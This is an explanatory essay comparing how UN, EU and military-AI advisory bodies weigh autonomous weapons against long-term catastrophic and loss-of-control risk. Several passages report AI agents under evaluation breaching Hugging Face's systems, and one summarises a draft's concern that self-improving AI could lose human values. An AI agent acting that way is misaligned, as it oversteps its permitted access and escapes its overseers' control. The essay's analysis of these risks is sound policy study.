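# How advisory bodies weigh military AI against long-term catastrophic AI risk

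## The bodies that give advice and the risks they compare

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) for the world's governments. The Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel's work to "the non-military domain".

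In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than the means of managing them, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also described harm that has already happened, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. In one short paragraph near the end, it explained why it had left out weapons and other military uses.

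This panel can't tell a minister whether military AI or AI that escapes its developers' control deserves more money and attention, because it is allowed to examine only one of them. Other advisory bodies have wider or narrower remits, but they all have to decide, in some form, whether to study weapons alongside the dangers of very advanced systems, and how either compares with the harm AI is doing now.

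### Who gives the advice

An advisory body is a group that a government or an international organisation appoints to give it expert advice, which it does not have to follow. The group's terms of reference are the document that sets out what it may and may not examine.

The simplest kind is the temporary expert commission, which meets, writes a report and disbands. The UN Secretary-General convened one in 2023, the AI Advisory Body, and it finished its work the next year. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, states that autonomous weapons raise "serious legal, security and humanitarian questions". The report also proposed a scientific panel. The General Assembly later excluded weapons from that panel's remit, so the panel can't raise the subject as the Advisory Body did.

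Military AI has had its own temporary commission, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). A 2023 summit on responsible military AI asked it to provide guidance to governments, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The commission reported in September 2025.

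A standing scientific panel remains in place and reports repeatedly. The new UN panel, for example, must report to governments every year, may issue shorter briefs in between, and synthesises existing research instead of doing its own. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel contrasts it with the earlier group, which was "time-bound" and "policy-oriented". The word "standing" slightly overstates the new panel's permanence, since the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027.

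Parliamentary committees call witnesses, usually in public, and report to their chamber. Britain's House of Lords appointed one in 2023 to examine AI in weapon systems. The members are politicians, so they rely on witnesses for technical judgement, but they can put awkward questions to a minister on the record, which a scientific panel seldom can.

A defence science board works for a ministry of defence. The classic example is the US Defense Science Board, founded in 1956. Such boards can see classified material, so some of their advice stays secret. They advise a military that wants to win wars, so they usually ask how to use a technology well and how to keep an adversary from using it better.

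Think tanks, such as SIPRI, advise without a mandate. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) partly fits this category. It is inside the UN, but it is autonomous, relies on voluntary contributions and chooses much of its own agenda.

Despite the word "experts" in its name, the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems is closer to a negotiation than to an advisory body. It meets in Geneva under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons. States themselves take part, and the group can agree on a text only by consensus.

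### How a brief, a membership and a sponsor shape what advisers can say

Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 states in the Geneva group disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons at issue. A few, among them China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to remove it because they feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects without killing anyone.

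Diplomats tightened the UN panel's limit in a similar way while drafting it. In a June text from the UN (2025), "non-military" only described the scope of an earlier agreement, but by the draft of 17 July from the UN (2025), it restricted the panel's own work. The limit affects more than weapons. The panel lists the misuse of chemical and biological technology by non-state groups among the questions on which science can't yet draw confident conclusions, but it treats such misuse in the military domain as outside its mandate. Whether the panel may study the same model and pathogen could therefore depend on who is using them.

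The panel also cannot tell governments what to do. This arrangement may be wise, but the panel had little choice about it, because the General Assembly had asked for reports that are policy-relevant and "non-prescriptive". Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, nevertheless presents it as a choice that protects the work from becoming politicised.

The panel's membership also influences its advice, though less visibly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. This is a sensible way to get a report that governments everywhere will read, but it also means that 40 people with very different backgrounds must broadly agree on the text. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility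 for AI*, argues that the search for neutrality affected even the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He has a point about the definition, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention developers. But he also quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the report doesn't leave people out throughout.

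Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He adds that a panel that can't reconcile these needs loses its authority.

The influence of sponsors is harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a UNIDIR study, names seven states and Microsoft as supporters of the programme that produced it. Two of those states, the Netherlands and South Korea, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and the study's leading recommendation is a UN process on military AI. Readers should know about this overlap, but it doesn't show that the funding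 led to the recommendation. Many states not listed as funders take a similar position (167 states voted for the 2025 resolution), and the authors take sole responsibility for their views.

GC REAIM's sponsor and its brief both favored starting from the assumption that armies will use AI, as a commission on "responsible" military AI does. In a submission to the UN, GC REAIM described how AI could make targeting more accurate and so potentially reduce the risk of collateral damage. The commission also examined risks, but a body like this has more room to advise on using military AI well than to advise against using it at all.

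### What counts as military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that even finance or procurement software falls within the military domain once an army runs it. They also found no agreement on where that domain ends. In some countries soldiers guard borders, help the police and deliver medical supplies after disasters, while in others the military's role covers little more than combat.

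An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states disagree about this definition. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, since a looser definition might include guided missiles. Most other states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too far.

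With a decision-support system, the software recommends and a human formally decides. The software might search battlefield data for valuable targets, or test plans within limits that officers set on area, time and collateral damage. Palayer and Bruun (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the previous year's SIPRI chapter, that diplomatic interest spread from weapons to these systems in 2023, and they cite the systems' reported use in Gaza and Ukraine. States have told the UN Secretary-General that AI may shorten the time available for targeting decisions. An officer with a few seconds to approve a recommendation formally makes the decision but has little chance to judge whether the recommendation is sound.

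The third example is AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and pass on their orders. Persi Paoli and colleagues admit that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of it partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making.

Much current AI does not belong to a single category in this scheme. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of tasks, and a military general staff can use it as readily as a law firm can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions vary between bodies.

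### Catastrophe, loss of control and near-term harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global or near-global scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or civilisation collapses permanently. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

Advisers don't always use the words so strictly. The UN panel illustrated its warning of catastrophic outcomes with a list of malicious uses that includes fraud and financial manipulation as well as biotechnology. European Union law has a related term, "systemic risk", for large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported a statement by Bengio that science can't currently rule out a catastrophe, caused either by an AI system on its own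 or by people using one maliciously. States at war would be a third route, which Bengio's panel isn't allowed to examine.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This wording follows the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's first brief. The panel was responding to an incident that summer. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) when they breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

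Diplomats who work on weapons use almost the same phrase for something different. In their talks, the loss of human control usually means that no person exercises enough judgement over a particular use of force. An autonomous weapon that does exactly what its designers intended, with nobody watching, would greatly alarm them. Under the panel's definition, this is not a loss of control, because the army can still recall the weapon or switch it off. Two advisory bodies can therefore both report on "loss of control" and cover almost entirely different subjects.

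Near-term harms are those already occurring or expected within a few years. They include discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and civilian deaths in AI-assisted targeting. Civilian reports rarely cover these deaths alongside the other harms, for the reason the UN panel gave.

### Three distinctions in one phrase

Military AI and long-term risk, often presented as the choice before advisers, are categories based on different criteria. "Military" describes who uses the system, while "long-term" describes when the harm comes and, for most people who use the term, also implies that the harm would be enormous. The differences between the five cases below become clear when user, timing and severity are considered separately.

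| Case | Who uses the system | How severe the harm is | When it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software takes a civilian for a fighter | Armed forces | Deaths in a strike, or many over a campaign | Now |
| AI in warning or command systems helps set off a nuclear exchange | Armed forces | Catastrophic, perhaps existential | Unknown; it need not wait for AGI |
| AI agents escape control in a civilian laboratory | A company | Anything from a contained breach to a global catastrophe | Limited incidents now; the severe form is uncertain |
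| A private group uses AI to help engineer a pandemic | Neither an army nor a laboratory | Catastrophic | Uncertain, possibly within years |
| A chatbot feeds a user's suicidal thoughts | The public, through a company's product | One life at a time, across a very large number of users | Now |

The targeting error and the nuclear exchange have the same kind of user but almost nothing else in common. Persi Paoli and colleagues give an example of a targeting error in which image-recognition software on a surveillance drone marks a civilian man as a combatant because most of the combatants in its training data were men. Better data and more careful officers could remedy that, but they would do little for a head of state who has minutes to judge a false alarm. The nuclear case is closer in severity to the runaway agents and the engineered pandemic, but an adviser who sorts risks by user will group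 it with the drone error.

A risk's timing doesn't determine its severity either. The Hugging Face breach has already happened, and people stopped it. The UN panel took it as evidence about more capable agents, but declined to predict a severe loss of control. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the panel misclassified the breach and would treat it as a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has tools. They see a present harm for which a company is responsible, while the panel also sees an early sign of something worse. Both readings can be true, and neither fits a scheme that classifies risks only as military or long-term.

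A body's terms of reference partly determine how it weighs risks, before its experts start work. The General Assembly set the UN panel's scope according to who uses the AI, so the panel may study a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI but not a nuclear war that AI helps to start, though both could kill similar numbers of people.

There are four positions on how to divide the work. Some advisers want one body to examine military AI and catastrophic risk together. Others prefer the UN's current arrangement, which keeps talks on non-military AI separate from talks on weapons and armed forces. Under a third approach, defence ministries and their advisers would take charge of advanced AI as a matter of national security. Some critics want advisers to deal first with the people AI is already harming, in war and outside it.

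## The case for one process covering both

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), set out much of the argument for examining weapons and runaway AI together in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* (2020). FLI is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on both. Aguirre wrote the essay for readers who fear human extinction but don't see autonomous weapons as their concern. He didn't propose a particular institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade and environmental treaties to examine the institutional question, but didn't come down for or against centralisation.

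The argument has four premises. First, armies and civilians use the same general-purpose models. Second, military rivalry makes everyone less careful with them. Third, negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would show whether states can agree on any limits to AI. Fourth, a body barred from examining military AI cannot describe the whole danger. All four are plausible, though the third is by far the weakest. Even someone who accepts all of them might prefer two bodies that work closely together to a single one.

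### One set of models, two sets of users

The UN AI Advisory Body wrote in 2024 that many AI technologies are more than dual-use, because people can so easily repurpose them. Its members contrasted AI with aviation and shipping. UN agencies can set rules for civilian aircraft without much trouble from air forces because airliners and bombers look clearly different, whereas there is no such visible difference between civilian and military general-purpose AI.

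The body thought the other obvious comparison, with nuclear technology, also failed. Nuclear bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and governments control much of the material and equipment needed to make them. The body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Inspectors looking for AI weapons would presumably visit many of the same companies and data centres as inspectors looking for runaway systems.

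Cihon and colleagues point out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, since all AI progress depends on those inputs. A panel that recommends licences for very large training runs is therefore also advising defence ministries, even if its remit stops it from mentioning them.

Some people object that AI is a loose collection of technologies with different risks, so it makes little sense to treat it as one subject. Cihon and colleagues reply that governments run ministries for environment and energy, which also have fuzzy boundaries. That answers the general objection but doesn't help much with the weapon FLI made famous in its film *Slaughterbots*, a tiny drone that hunts people on its own. Aguirre describes it as essentially a micro-drone, a bullet and some smartphone components. Building one doesn't require a frontier language model. So the shared models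 link catastrophic risk quite closely to military planning, intelligence and decision-support systems, but only loosely to small armed drones like those in the film.

Supporters of a joint process can still point to chemical controls as a precedent. The Advisory Body cites the long history of controls on dual-use chemicals, in which states limited access to them, set rules for storing and using them, and banned making them into weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers ordinary factories because the ingredients are found there. States dealt with industrial solvents and artillery shells under one treaty, though these have less in common than a chatbot and a targeting program.

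### Rivalry and carelessness

Aguirre worries that a company or country will skip time-consuming precautions if it thinks coming second would be a disaster. People have long made this argument about AGI, and it also applies to weapons, where the arms race is literal. He adds that such races are easy to lose and hard to win. A country can lose by falling behind, but it can also lose by keeping up if the competition leaves everyone in more danger.

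He also describes how rivalry could affect the design of a weapon. Commanders want to know in advance what their weapon will attack and when. But if it has to fight other autonomous weapons, an enemy can exploit anything predictable about it, so the designers have a reason to let it improvise and to make it react faster than a person can follow. The clear rules and pause for human approval that a safety engineer would ask for are weaknesses in a fight between machines.

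Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) raise a further concern in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, that adopting autonomous weapons threatens the free exchange of ideas among AI researchers. This would matter for catastrophic risk too, since outsiders can't check a model or a safety method that a government keeps secret. They also argue that the danger from autonomous weapons depends on fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from superintelligence, but has had comparatively little attention. If they're right, it's odd for an inquiry into AI risk to cover superintelligence and leave out the nearer, less speculative danger of autonomous weapons.

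A commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that military work could be good for safety because weapons programmes give engineers a chance to practise building autonomous systems responsibly, and a ban would remove that opportunity. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, and that engineers would still have plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems to practise on. This answers the objection to a ban, but it also grants that military programmes can teach people something about safety, which is in tension with the claim that they erode it.

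Cihon and colleagues raise the separate doubt that the problem may be geopolitical and have little to do with how institutions are organised. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. A new central institution might leave that conflict unresolved and "just add a layer of complexity".

This would be a serious problem for a regulator. It is less of a problem for advisers, who can report on a rivalry without having to end it. They would want better evidence than Aguirre gives, though. He reasons from incentives and the history of nuclear weapons, and he doesn't cite a case in which a developer dropped a safety test because a foreign rival was catching up.

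### Weapons as a first test

Aguirre calls the governance of autonomous weapons a "dry-run" for the governance of AGI. An agreement to hold back AGI would require rival powers, including their armed forces, to give up something they want. States are not used to doing this with AI, and he doubts that they could learn to do it quickly.

He thought weapons would be the easiest place to start. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them, the public dislikes them, and in 2020 he saw little strong corporate interest in the issue. He also thought the two problems had a lot in common. Both involve secrecy, unclear responsibility and systems that surprise their makers. In both, the danger comes first from systems that work badly and later from systems that work well.

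This is also where Aguirre comes closest to criticising separate processes. Civilian institutions such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tend to keep military matters off the agenda so that their members can agree. He thinks this avoids the questions of national power that would dominate a race to AGI, so work on civilian questions gives diplomats the wrong practice.

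The same critical reader asked what anyone had learned about AGI from the Ottawa Treaty, which banned anti-personnel landmines, a crude kind of autonomous weapon. The reader suggested that it might be easier to start with civilian AI or supercomputing. Aguirre answered that the ban on biological weapons was a better comparison, and that an easy agreement on something nobody cares about proves very little, since a test is only informative if armies have something at stake.

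That's a good answer, but it raises a problem for his own proposal. He suggests that states begin by prohibiting the weapons that are easiest to abuse and that give major powers little real military advantage. States might well agree to that, but their agreement wouldn't tell us much about AGI, which could offer a larger military advantage than any weapon now in use. An informative test has to involve something the major powers want, and they may well fail it.

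Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who presented their work at a machine-learning conference, were pessimistic about a ban for this reason. They would have preferred that nobody developed "killer robots", but they think there are already too many and that armies find them too useful to give up. States have tended to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and autonomous weapons aren't necessarily either. They instead want limits on development, use and degree of autonomy, so that autonomous weapons support human-operated ones without replacing them. Aguirre could accept most of this, since his own list includes rules on tracking, proliferation and human control for whatever states don't prohibit.

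Another commenter on Aguirre's essay was more sceptical still, and thought FLI had never shown that extra legislation would work or do more good than harm. The commenter argued that people have often overestimated what regulation can solve and have done a great deal of damage as a result. Aguirre's case relies heavily on precedent, and precedents can be bad. Cihon and colleagues warn that if a flagship effort on AI fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in better proposals that come later. After a failed weapons treaty, ministers could conclude that limiting AI is hopeless in general, when the failure showed only that limiting weapons is hard.

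Keeping the test separate also has a practical advantage. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal to split military AI into several small treaties, on testing standards, liability and limits to use, so that powerful states could join some without accepting all of them. If agreement comes this way, tying weapons to AGI in one process would slow it down. The first-test premise gives people who worry about extinction much more reason to follow the weapons talks closely than to merge those talks with their own.

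### Seeing the whole risk

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as replacements, but these are potent greenhouse gases. For decades one set of officials promoted them while another tried to slow global warming, and states resolved the conflict only by amending the treaty nearly thirty years later. Cihon and colleagues use this case to show what can happen when separate bodies each do their own job properly and nobody has authority over the overlap.

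A civilian panel might recommend that governments keep the most capable AI models under tight state control, so that terrorists can't get them, without asking what those governments' armed forces would then do with the models. A weapons adviser sitting on a different body might have spotted the problem at once.

One scope that Cihon and colleagues suggest for a central body is a group of high-risk applications that includes cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, other advanced military uses, and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They don't endorse this group over the alternatives. But it sorts AI by how much harm it could do, whereas the UN's scientific panel has to sort it by who is using it. A government that wants to know what could go most badly wrong needs something like this harm-based grouping.

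One body may not need to cover everything, though, since separate organisations sometimes coordinate without a superior. Several have cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own remits because climate negotiators asked them to, and scattered trade agreements eventually merged into the World Trade Organization (WTO). A Carnegie Endowment (2024) working paper argues that some fragmentation in AI governance is inevitable, and criticises the lack of expert attention to how strategic rivalry will constrain new institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* goes further and describes 2025 as the year the ideal of one coherent system gave way to a patchwork.

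They are probably right about where rules will come from, but advice is different because dozens of regulators can read the same report. The patchwork also mainly burdens those with the least power. Every organisation has to find its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce, and small countries and charities can't send people to every meeting. Powerful states can also move a subject to whichever forum suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, steering it away from the UN's trade and development conference and eventually into the WTO. A government with a choice of advisers could similarly quote whichever body isn't allowed to discuss military uses of AI, such as drones.

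Central bodies have their own problems, one of which is that negotiations can take longer with more members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which an institution can have many members or strict rules but seldom both. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explores a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on general terms and leave the detail to later protocols.

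An advisory body has no rules to enforce, so what it risks by taking on more members and subjects is speaking less plainly, because more people can object to any given sentence. Two official bodies have covered both weapons and very advanced AI, and comparing their drafts with their final texts shows which sentences they cut.

### The EU expert group and its lost red lines

In December 2018 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft ethics guidelines with a section on "critical concerns". Four were about existing or foreseeable uses of AI: identifying people without their consent, systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth covered "potential longer-term concerns".

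On weapons, the experts warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of battlefields where people have given up almost all control. They added that such weapons might reduce collateral damage, for example by selectively saving children. They also backed a European Parliament resolution from that September calling for a common, legally binding position.

The passage on the longer term listed conscious machines, machines that form their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The experts called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but thought the possible harm justified spending money to learn more. In a footnote, they explained that a system that kept building more powerful successors might lose human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. This was an unusually clear account of the problem that worries Aguirre for an official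 document of 2018.

The members hadn't agreed on any of the section on concerns in the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). A note at the head of the section acknowledged this and asked the public for comments, and a separate note called the longer-term passage "highly controversial". An earlier draft had been tougher. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked version contained a list of "Red Lines", uses of AI that should not happen on EU territory at all. The red lines had become concerns by the time the public saw the draft, so the more than 500 comments that followed can't have caused that change.

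The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April. It kept the weapons passage, and Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that the experts still supported Parliament's call for a common EU position and for a binding international ban. The guidelines also kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, with a request for regular assessments. But the experts moved AGI and conscious machines into a footnote, which added that many people consider them unrealistic, and cut the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values.

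Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define what Europe should never do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated face recognition and covert AI. He said industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and the word "non-negotiable" was removed too.

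Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and trade associations among the 52 members, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, supported Metzinger's account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. On the day of publication, Euronews (2019) quoted IBM, another member, praising a "thoughtful approach". This was the closest thing to an industry reply, but it doesn't address the charge. A better defence might be that the guidelines were voluntary, so they couldn't have forbidden anything whatever they called it, and that bans are a job for legislators. Metzinger would agree that bans are up to legislators, but he complained that companies use long debates about ethics to delay the laws.

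The dispute over long-term risk divided the group differently. Two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed in, according to Klöver and Fanta, who give no response from either. Klöver and Fanta also write that the section "disappeared completely", which isn't quite right, because a paragraph remains. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agrees with Metzinger about how the guidelines turned out, but he is hardly a neutral witness, because the two had worked together on passages that the group rejected.

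If these accounts are accurate, the group gave up firm prohibitions to keep its industry members and, separately, gave up most of its detail on AGI to keep some of its academics. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone traded coverage of weapons for coverage of AGI, or that either subject displaced the other. The weapons passage may have stayed in because it committed the experts to little, since Parliament had already taken the position they endorsed.

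Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, called the affair ethical white-washing, though he also told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines were the best document on the subject anywhere. The compromise didn't gain the group much influence either. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Der Tagesspiegel, that the Commission hadn't listened to its own experts when it wrote its White Paper on AI.

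### The UN Advisory Body: a box on weapons and an agency for later

The UN's AI Advisory Body was required by its terms of reference to avoid duplicating forums that already dealt with AI, which might have been a reason to leave weapons to the diplomats in Geneva. But the terms also allowed it to make detailed recommendations for a new international agency. Its members held three sessions with outside experts on peace and security, and they put most of their conclusions about weapons into a single box in their final report of September 2024.

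In the box, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated", on legal and moral grounds. It wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. By its count, 120 states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for states to finish negotiating one by 2026, and the body urged governments to do so.

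Besides the treaty, the body recommended that states use their contracts with weapons manufacturers to require legal and technical reviews. It said states should share methods for testing military AI and keep powerful systems away from criminals and terrorists, including by taking care over how armies dispose of old ones. It also suggested independent advisory boards to scrutinise military AI from design to retirement.

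But the box is not part of the report's seven formal recommendations, which call for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None is about weapons. The closest connection is a footnote that lists the Office for Disarmament Affairs among the UN offices that could contribute to the policy dialogue. A government could therefore carry out all seven recommendations without acting on the box, and when states created the panel, they left military AI out.

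Long-term risk also got little attention. The members wrote that they had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared extinction, that they didn't know what the future would bring, and that they had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks". Their own poll of experts had found more worry about AI in armed conflict than about systems acting unintentionally on their own. Caution about predictions is sensible, but it's a weaker reason to concentrate on the near term, because someone who doesn't know whether a technology could cause extinction has a good reason to find out.

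The body returned to the subject in the last pages, where it considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend one. It said that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It named three developments that might change its answer: the prospect of AI systems that people can't control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and any sign of emerging "superintelligence", which it said was absent from the systems of 2024.

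These thresholds are useful because they commit a mainstream UN body to the view that loss of control would justify a much stronger institution. But they are very loose, and the body set no measure for deciding whether the Hugging Face breach showed the prospect of uncontrollable AI or showed that control still works, since people stopped it. The body wanted the scientific panel to keep watch and left any decision to governments, although it also warned that waiting for the threat to appear may leave too little time to respond.

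The Advisory Body outlined an agency that would have covered both military AI and long-term catastrophic risk, but put the idea off. The agency's possible tasks included setting safety standards for AI, investigating incidents, and monitoring systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of the laws of war. The same inspectors could have examined a swarm of armed drones and a model that had escaped from its developer.

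It's harder to say who gave up what than in the European case. The report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The members included Dignum, who had reportedly been ready to leave the EU group over its long-term passage, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI with Aguirre and others. The report doesn't record how they argued, but its structure does show a ranking, with weapons in a box, superintelligence in the closing reflections, and the formal recommendations reserved for what the members thought the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

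Critics of joint processes can't use these two episodes to prove that a wide remit produces weak advice unless they can also point to a narrow remit that produced something stronger. The Geneva talks have covered only autonomous weapons for years, and in 2020 Cihon and colleagues already described them as so slow that frustrated campaigners had threatened to take the subject elsewhere.

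## The case for separate civilian and military processes

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved two resolutions calling for more international scrutiny of military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, names Russia and the United States as the notable opponents. Three months later the General Assembly appointed the members of its civilian AI panel by 117 votes to 2. Russia and China both voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

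Advocates of separate processes can base much of their political case on Russia's two positions. Russia seems willing to accept an international panel on AI as long as the panel does not deal with its armed forces. If the panel's remit had covered weapons, Russia would probably have opposed it, and other military powers might have done the same.

### Which states take part

The United States doesn't fit this pattern. It voted against the panel's members too, joined only by Paraguay, although the panel isn't allowed to examine American weapons. Leaving out military AI therefore didn't win over the country with the leading AI companies, but it may have helped keep any government, including the American one, from forcing a vote when the panel was founded. According to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the General Assembly had founded the panel by consensus the previous August.

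The vote counts also give little support to the case for separation. The General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, received 159 votes, 42 more than the panel's members did. Turnout probably explains some of the difference, since 72 of the UN's 193 member states neither voted on the members nor formally abstained. Still, most governments are evidently willing to discuss military AI at the UN, and keeping it out of the civilian panel is a concession to a few powerful states that are not.

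That concession may be worth making, because an advisory body on AI is much less useful if the main military powers ignore it. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023, show how hard it is to keep them involved. GC REAIM counted 58 states that endorsed the first summit's call to action and 63 that endorsed the second summit's blueprint. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reported that only 35 of the 85 states at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China declined.

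Supporters of separation will see A Coruña as a warning of what might have happened to a joint panel. Those who favour one process could answer that states leave the military talks so easily because nothing else they want depends on staying. Both views are guesses, since nobody has tried a joint process, but the first requires fewer assumptions.

Many governments also wanted the civilian panel to address needs that have little to do with war. China urged it to treat "capacity-building" as a core issue, and Iran wanted developing countries to benefit from impartial scientific guidance, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A government that needs trained engineers and computing power has good reason to fear a dispute about drones taking up the panel's time.

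Leaving military AI off the panel's agenda did not keep conflicts between states out of its work entirely. Digital Watch also reported that Ukraine supported the initiative but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia, and abstained in the vote.

### Law, expertise and secrets

The law of armed conflict and product safety law treat harm to bystanders very differently. In war, the principle of distinction requires armies to tell fighters from civilians, and proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A lawful strike may therefore kill bystanders. Consumer product regulators have no comparable test, since no benefit to the buyer could justify killing bystanders.

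Military lawyers also have their own procedures. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, about violations by people under their control and failed to act. An adviser on targeting software needs to know these rules, which rarely matter for advice on chatbots.

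The technical work differs too. GC REAIM discusses model cards, which are short documents describing a system's performance, limits and intended uses. The commissioners think these are valuable for civilian uses but insufficient for armed forces, which often can't publish such information and have to expect an enemy to deceive the system. Civilian safety teams also worry about hostile users, but usually not about electronic warfare.

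Secrecy is another reason for separate processes. Many states are reluctant to let outsiders examine their military technology, and GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the security interests behind this reluctance as legitimate. A defence ministry is very unlikely to give test results for a new missile to 40 scientists from around the world, including several from rival countries.

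Civilian panels' lack of access to classified information is a good argument for giving sensitive work to people with security clearance, but an international commission on military AI doesn't have that access either. GC REAIM compiled its catalogue of military uses largely from press reports, company web pages and official announcements, which a civilian panel could also have read. National defence boards do see classified information, but other governments have no particular reason to trust those boards.

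The two fields also share experts. Three of GC REAIM's 17 commissioners, Stuart Russell, Balaraman Ravindran and Yi Zeng, are in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. GC REAIM recommended standard risk assessments for military systems and wanted them to work alongside civilian ones, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

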